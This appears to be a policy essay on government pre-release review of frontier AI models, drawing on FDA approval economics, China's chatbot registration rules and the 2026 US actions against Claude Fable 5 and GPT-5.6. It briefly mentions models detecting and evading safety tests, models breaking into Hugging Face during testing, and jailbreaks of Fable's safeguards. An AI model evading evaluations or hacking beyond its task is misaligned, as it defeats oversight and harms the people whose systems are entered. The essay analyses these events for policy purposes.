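| V | Value of releasing a safe model | $20 billion |

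With these numbers, review prevents $1 billion of expected harm per model (0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion). If the agency never refuses a safe model, review can take up to two months before the delay costs more than the harm it prevents. If it wrongly refuses one safe model in 100, those refusals cost about $0.2 billion per model reviewed, and the limit falls to about 1.6 months.

The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody yet knows how to estimate well for a frontier model.

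| Chance that a model is dangerous | Longest worthwhile delay, no wrongful refusals | Longest worthwhile delay, 1% wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 months | 19.7 months |
| 0.02 | 2 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.002 | 0.2 months | None |

In the bottom row, the loss from wrongful refusals alone is twice the harm prevented, so the review would be a mistake even if it took no time. An agency whose reviews mostly cover harmless models therefore has to be very accurate, which is a good reason to limit review to a few of the most capable models.

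Someone who considers the three values of p equally likely should use their average, 0.074, rather than the middle value. The longest worthwhile delay is then 7.4 months, assuming no wrongful refusals. Nearly all of that comes from the highest and most pessimistic estimate, so the argument for a long review depends on how seriously one takes that estimate.

The other numbers are easy to get wrong too. H should include only harm that a refusal would prevent. If a similar open-weight model comes out a few months later and attackers switch to it, a refusal might prevent only a fifth of the damage, and the two-month limit would shrink to 12 days. The limit also falls in proportion to s, the share caught. If models could detect most tests and the review caught only 5 percent of the dangerous models, the limit would be six days.

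B can be smaller than it looks, because customers can keep using the previous model while they wait and lose only the difference between the two. And m should count only the extra time, so a review that runs alongside the developer's own testing may add very little to it. In this example, an extra $50 million in testing costs per model would shorten the worthwhile delay by only three days. For drugs, by contrast, Carpenter and Ezell consider the tests the main expense.

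The inequality also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion, though many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. And it doesn't count models that companies never develop because approval is too much trouble. The longest-running argument about the FDA centres on that omission.

### What drug approval has cost

In the classic study, published in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that their drugs worked, had left patients better off. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year in the rest of the decade. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand for prescriptions, and then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. His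 prediction was close to the old rate, so he attributed almost all of the fall to the amendments.

He then looked for the benefit. If the amendments had kept many useless drugs off the market, the drugs approved afterward should have kept their sales better than older drugs did, as doctors learned which ones worked. He found little sign of this. Overall, he estimated that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

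Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in Britain, where companies didn't yet have to prove that a drug worked. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the two countries in 1978 and found that research productivity fell in both, but considerably more in the United States. This suggests that the amendments caused only part of the decline. Critics also objected that simply counting new drugs gives a near-copy of an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

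The most serious objection is to how Peltzman measured the benefit. He assumed that doctors would notice when a drug didn't work and stop prescribing it. But when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products marketed before the 1962 amendments, it judged about 30 percent of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. If they couldn't tell which drugs worked, sales figures were a poor way to measure what the amendments achieved.

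Peltzman's result is worrying for AI because most of the cost came from products that never appeared, and no agency can count those. His finding about ineffective drugs is less relevant to an approval process that tests only for catastrophic misuse. Customers can usually tell whether a model writes good code, though they may not be able to tell whether software that ranks job applicants picks good cashiers.

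### Faster reviews and stricter standards

Some of the delay was due only to a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application, and in return the agency hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. Over the next decade, the typical time to approve a standard drug fell from roughly two years to a little over one.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was due to faster reviews, they estimated the loss at about 56,000 years. Their comparison attributes the whole improvement in review times to the fees, which is generous because those times had already begun to fall. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that review times depended on the number of reviewers, not on whether fees or taxes paid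 for them.

Deadlines may have been riskier than extra staff. In 2008, Carpenter and two other researchers also found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline lowers both m and s in the inequality, while more reviewers can lower m without lowering s. An AI agency that wanted quick decisions would do better to ask Congress for more staff than for a strict time limit.

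Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat found that the FDA's standard of proof is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. A typical trial accepts a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. They calculated the chance that would do the least total harm, counting both the patients who take useless drugs and the patients who go without useful ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was between about 24 and 28 percent, so by this measure the FDA was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the FDA was somewhat too lenient.

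The calculation assumes the supply of experimental drugs would stay the same. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence for pancreatic cancer drugs, companies might submit weaker drugs, and the best threshold would then be stricter than 24 percent. The general idea should still apply to AI. For a model whose main benefit was helping defenders repair software, an agency could accept less evidence if access were restricted to those defenders than if the model's weights were published.

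Anyone who wants quicker approval on weaker evidence has to care whether companies finish the follow-up studies they promise. In the study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had completed only 26 of 85 such studies and submitted another 8 for the FDA to review, leaving 51 neither finished nor submitted. The study was descriptive and covered a single year's approvals, so it doesn't show that patients were harmed or that other years were as bad. An AI agency could avoid the same result by making each approval expire after, for example, a year unless the developer had finished the promised work. This would work only for models that the developer hosts.

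### Waiting or learning from use

Economists have also modeled when society should hold back AI as a whole. Their conclusions differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn whether a new technology is dangerous just by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, even if nobody uses the technology. Waiting therefore provides information and sacrifices only the extra output from adopting sooner, so the best policy is to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the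 least damage.

Their illustration assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10 percent, to allow for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent.

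| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors that should have adopted it after 20 years | About 3% | About 5% |
| After 40 years | About 78% | About 30% |
| Time to full adoption | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

The percentages follow from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, which surprisingly implies that the better technology should spread more slowly in the long run. This is because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities and that people discount the future by only 4 percent a year. At that rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year forever is worth about $71 today, but if it grows by 3.8 percent it is worth $500. The result therefore depends on damage growing indefinitely. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, they find instead that faster growth is a reason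 to adopt sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they don't pay for all the damage it may cause. A tax set separately for each sector would fix this, but the government would need to know how much damage to expect in each one. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. The order matters because a use that is terrible for society may be very profitable, and they give disinformation on social media as an example.

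Acemoglu and Lensman propose instead to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date and leave the others free to use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox and compare it to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The rule governs use, so the paper supports restricting AI in hospitals or power stations more than it supports delaying a model's release. They call the paper a first attempt and advise caution about its conclusions.

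In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that they discover it sooner the more they use it. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a technology brings benefits of $1 billion in each of two periods, has a 30 percent chance of doing $4 billion of damage in each, and that full use in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first.

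Adopting the technology loses $0.2 billion on average in the first period. If it proves harmful, people stop using it, and if it doesn't, they gain another $1 billion. The second period is worth 0.7 × 0.9, or $0.63 billion, so adopting the technology is worth $0.43 billion overall. A government that refused to allow it because of the first period's expected loss would never learn whether it was harmful, though it probably wasn't.

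If people can't stop using the technology, the same decision loses $0.38 billion. Partial adoption can then be best. With a 25 percent chance of harm, for instance, adopting the technology everywhere at once and not adopting it at first would both gain nothing on average, while starting at half scale would gain about $0.17 billion.

Each assumption fits some kinds of AI. Nobody learned much about how chatbots affect homework until students had them. The job applicants in Denver would probably be better off if the retail chain tried its software in a few shops and checked the results. Developers can learn whether a model is able to break into networks before anyone outside the laboratory uses it, at least if they isolate the test properly. Learning from use is a bad approach to the risk of biological weapons. A developer could withdraw its model after an attack, which makes the adoption reversible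 in Gans's sense, but withdrawing it would not undo the deaths.

Guerreiro and colleagues included both in a 2025 version of their paper. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or should go through limited trials and attacks by testers. It then uses the results to decide whether to release the model or withdraw it. The researchers rejected a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. A confident developer and a worried one would respond differently to the same tax even if their models were equally dangerous.

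A newer proposal is to limit how quickly a company can scale up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning over time with learning from use. The regulator works out how far it would scale up if it ran the company itself, using only what it knows, and sets that as the maximum. It then raises the maximum faster or slower as evidence comes in. The company can scale up more slowly.

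No other policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the limit, whatever the company knows and however much it stands to gain. The proof relies on the company knowing at least as much as the regulator and being more willing to take risks. If such a company stays below the limit, it has probably learned something bad, and society benefits from its caution. The limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later have reason to replace.

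Approval before release is a crude way to limit how quickly a model spreads, because it allows no users until the agency decides and any number afterwards. A gradual limit for a hosted model might allow 10,000 users in the first month and a million in the third, if nothing had gone wrong. Delay would then do less harm, because some customers would get the model immediately, and their use would produce evidence that a test can't. A gradual limit couldn't work for published weights, because the developer can't control how many people use them.

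Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be or how to enforce them. In early June 2026 they wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that any such policy might not be warranted for some time. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following month. Those models had no customers, so a limit on the number of users wouldn't have stopped them. The limit would have had to apply to how quickly OpenAI expanded its own tests.

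## What has happened when governments vetted AI models before release?

China and the United States have both made AI companies wait for officials before offering a model to the public. China has done so since August 2023, under published rules. The United States began in June 2026 with a letter to one company and a request to another, soon after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any power to license.

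### China's register of public chatbots

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers almost any chatbot. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, such as those it uses only internally.

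The procedure is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence. The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the file to Beijing. The company can't legally launch the model until the regulator accepts the application. Officials also test the model themselves by asking it questions.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes what the company has to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A third set contains questions it should answer,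 many of them about China's politics, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

Developers can therefore look up the pass marks, but the tests mostly measure what a chatbot will say. The 2024 standard lists malicious software, biological weapons and models that deceive people as long-term concerns, but sets no tests for them. A Chinese logistics company would learn very little from the standard about whether a registered model could help someone break into the company's network.

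The wait for approval varies. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou startup told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time after a process lasting months. That is one company's experience, but it suggests that published pass marks don't always make the decision predictable.

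The regulator registered 238 services in 2024, about 20 a month, bringing the total to 302. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The regulator publishes the names of the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate.

Researchers have studied how vetting affects speech more than how it affects safety. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and Western models. DeepSeek's model and Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. Registration can't explain the whole difference, because China censored websites long before it had chatbots and some of these models learned from censored text. But a company that has to pass a refusal test before launch has a reason to train its model to refuse.

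The rules haven't kept Chinese developers from reaching the frontier. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above the newest American models on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Small companies that build an app on a registered model go through a lighter procedure. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese AI regulation is more lenient than it looks, because the state wants the industry to grow, and that it gives the public little protection. The Wall Street Journal reported that none of the 117 products approved by March 2024 came from outside China. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so their absence from the list isn't evidence that the regulator rejected them.

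### From Mythos Preview to a cancelled ceremony

The American sequence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at exploiting security flaws. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, but it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

The government already tested some models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Görgen (2026) reports 40 such evaluations in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. On 5 May the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. CAISI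 removed the details of the agreements from its website within days.

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which risky models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). If the government had followed this literally, a developer would have had to prove its model safe before anyone could use it.

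The White House's draft order was much weaker. According to Görgen, who relies on a copy leaked to Politico, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. Under one clause, the order could not be read as creating a licence requirement. The only mandatory provision required the attorney general to enforce computer crime law against people who use AI to break into systems.

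Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with the heads of the main AI companies present, but he called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The Washington Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had each spoken to Trump in the preceding hours. The report is evidence of who had access to the president, but it doesn't establish what changed his mind.

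### Thirty days before what?

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and could help it choose the partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

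Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't specify when the public gets a model, although news reports often described the process as a 30-day review before public release. The government gets the model first, and then trusted partners, which the order doesn't define, get "early access" for an unspecified time. A developer that followed every step could therefore keep a model from ordinary customers for much longer than 30 days.

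The order did not rely on any statute that would let the president require a licence, and according to Just Security, the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt to require one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and that the government would miss some models if a major developer declined to take part. One of the agencies involved, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

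The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, because a mandatory system would need the kind of government benchmark that the order commissioned. That is a fair point, though a classified benchmark is hard for outsiders to check or improve. In the week after the signing, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

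### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the general public. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

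In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

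The public record confirms the letter and the shutdown, but not the government's motives. The jailbreak report reportedly came from researchers at Amazon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The first explanation is about the company's behaviour and the second is mostly about the government's vulnerability. Neither establishes how much more dangerous Fable was than models already on sale.

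If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the government published no evidence against it.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for an export. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

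Commerce also had to treat use of the model as an export. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable receives answers, never the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can use the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. That reply looks weak, because the export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

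The government lifted the controls a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and dealing with security problems, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) notes that the returned version of Fable also passed more requests to weaker models. The 19-day figure does not reflect this drawback of the intervention.

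### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the government's first such request before a release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. It gave a small group of companies access on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July.

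Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of participating companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government", which could mean only that it gave officials the names. If officials approved each customer, the arrangement was much closer to licensing than if they were only told who the customers were.

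OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad launch, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It said the process keeps the best tools from developers and from the people who defend computer systems.

### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August. On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies on it and said the White House would not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* noted the worry that companies that hadn't been briefed might stay out simply because they didn't know what they would be joining.

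According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the framework excludes open-source models, which nobody can recall after release. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to reveal whether they took part, and nobody has to publish the results. The public therefore can't tell whether a review has ever found a problem or led a developer to fix one.

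The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the documents. A White House spokesperson replied that the documents being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which the nonprofit shared with Gary Marcus, the critic who had called for an FDA-style review in 2023. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement.

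On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord, which he did publish. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls are supposed to work during both training and deployment, and to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. As written, the accord therefore covers tests like those that led to the summer's break-ins, which a review before launch would miss.

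The accord creates no legal duties, however. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

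### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. After the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. Adam Conner wrote both this article for the centre, a left-leaning think tank, and *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare, so the two count as one opinion.

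Many others share his view, though, including people who usually oppose AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it de facto licensing. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence.

"There will not be an FDA for AI," the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July, two days after Fable came back (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) relays the interview). He objected to an agency that would require a team of lawyers before a company could release anything. He was right that no such agency existed, since there was no application form and no law required developers to seek approval. But Anthropic still had to negotiate with the White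 House in private, without the form and deadline that would at least have told it what it had to do.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as having both required tests and a veto based on the results. In 2026, the United States had parts of this but hadn't combined them. The government stopped Fable, but apparently because of one outside report. Anthropic says officials had spent weeks helping to test the model's safeguards before launch. Officials saw GPT-5.6 before making a request that had no legal force. The August framework provides for tests but, as far as anyone knows, no formal veto.

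So "licensing in practice" reasonably describes the pressure on the largest developers in June and early July, but it is less certain that it describes what followed. The best evidence against that description would be a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway. This could already have happened without the public knowing, because companies don't have to disclose whether they took part.

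### Was it retaliation?

Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that companies that refuse these supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because Anthropic had let the government test the model but reportedly refused a request to hold back the release.

An earlier dispute with Anthropic also gave reason to suspect a grudge. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies denied that the dispute had anything to do with Fable.

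Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to show that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The limits do make it less likely that the government was acting purely on a grudge against Anthropic, but it didn't treat the two companies alike.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
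| How the government acted | An order requiring an export licence | A request |
| When | After the public launch | Before the launch |
| Who had access at first | No customers | About 20 companies |
| Time until broad access | 19 days | 13 days |

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI hadn't launched yet, so a request was enough, and it had already seen what happened to Anthropic. The record is consistent with a real security concern, hostility to an uncooperative company, or both. An official finding explaining the decision might have settled the question, but the government didn't publish one.

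### Political leverage

An article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes a broader argument about abuse that doesn't depend on what happened to Anthropic. If a company can't earn anything from a new model until the White House approves it, the White House can demand concessions in return. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones might concern what the model says. The article cites China as the example to avoid, because its government can veto both AI products and the answers they give.

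Conner suggests that the US president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without having to tell anyone. He could also delay one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner presents these as possibilities, not as actual events, but they are hard to dismiss when the list of partners is secret.

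Just Security adds that the leading companies may gain from such a system too. If they help choose the partners and write the rules, they can keep smaller rivals out and borrow the government's authority for their own products. The companies briefed on the framework in August were among the largest in the field. But OpenAI's complaint about limited access shows that the leading companies don't always welcome such limits.

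Defenders of vetting can answer that Congress could write the standard and the courts could enforce it. But the Chinese rules show that a written standard isn't enough on its own. A developer in Hangzhou can look up the pass marks, but the first group of risks it has to test for is political. To protect companies, a standard must be limited to risks like hacking and weapons, and a judge must be able to overrule the official. China's standard isn't limited in this way, and its courts are unlikely to overrule the internet regulator on political speech.

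### What a statute would have changed

Secrecy is the easiest fault to remove while still vetting models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to how this one works. The US government has long published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing which abilities trigger a review and keeping secret the attacks they use in testing. A threshold based on training compute would be easier to publish but much less useful.

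A secret evaluation also fails at one of its main purposes. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people want a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that a secret result doesn't give them one. That is true for the public, but a secret test could still help protect government networks if it leads someone to repair them.

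The government also gave no reasons and offered no appeal because it was acting without a statute. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks a formal system would have been better than this one, because regulators would have to decide on technical grounds, give their reasons publicly and let companies contest them. Anthropic, which was more sympathetic to regulation, took a similar position. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills now before Congress would create such a process.

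Some of these problems would remain under any statute. OpenAI's objection that limits keep good tools from defenders applies to every restriction, however fair. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that in the Fable case, the security specialist Katie Moussouris thought the information the jailbreak produced was much more useful to defenders than to attackers. Even with a good statute, a regulator would still have had to weigh the benefit to defenders against the risk of helping attackers.

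It would also have had to decide how effective a safeguard must be. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. A statute could distinguish a narrow jailbreak, which works for a few requests, from a universal one, which removes most of the safeguards. Officials would then have to classify each new technique, probably in a hurry and with the developer disputing their conclusion.

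Even a better review before launch would not have removed the need to act afterwards, because somebody will find jailbreaks in models that have already passed. The FDA can withdraw a drug when problems emerge after approval, and an AI regulator would need a similar power for hosted models. A statute could add a graduated response, such as limiting hacking-related requests for a week while the developer makes repairs, before officials consider shutting off a product for every customer.

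The shutdown raised doubts abroad about relying on American models. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that the United States' ability to cut off access overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. A French company can instead download a Chinese model that Washington can't shut off. A published procedure with notice and an appeal would probably make American models less risky to rely on, but Washington could still cut off access.

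## What kind of regulator has been proposed for frontier AI?

By December 2026, politicians and companies had put forward several designs for an American AI regulator. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it six weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The bill would require public reasons and an appeal for such orders, neither of which the department provided.

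None of them had become law. The bills now before Congress will lapse when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. President Trump, who could veto anything that passed, has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

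### Four designs side by side

The FRONTIER Act relies on private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department to check the largest developers. It also lets the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make the NSA review models before release.

The Standard reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department is ready. The House version is called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the company has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which only a federal judge could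 halt a model.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | American AI Security Act | Sanders-Casar bills | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage? | Over 10^26 training operations, with more duties for companies that spend and earn more | "Covered" foundation models, under rules from Commerce | At least 10^25 training operations | The most powerful models |
| Is approval needed before release? | No | In effect yes, unless the NSA is late | No release of new models during the pause | No |
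| Who has to prove what? | Commerce must justify an order if the developer asks for a hearing | The NSA makes recommendations, and the developer must carry them out | Developers must wait, whatever they can prove | Commerce must persuade a judge |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA, through its recommendations | The law itself, then the new department | A federal judge in Washington |
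| What if the regulator is late? | A temporary order lapses after 45 days at most | The developer can release the model | The pause continues | The model stays available |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | The review comes before release or a substantial update | Yes, including training | A judge could block a model's use as well as its release |

Two other bills fall between these. A Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model, but opponents blocked it in September. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The act would also require companies to build the technical means to do so.

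None of the four designs in the table copies the FDA's requirement for proof of safety and effectiveness before sale. The American AI Security Act comes closest because it combines a mandatory review with the power to hold back a model.

### Verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model by the time it is deployed and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The second tier covers developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. They must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it, and regularly send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They must also register and pay a fee before they develop or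 run a frontier model.

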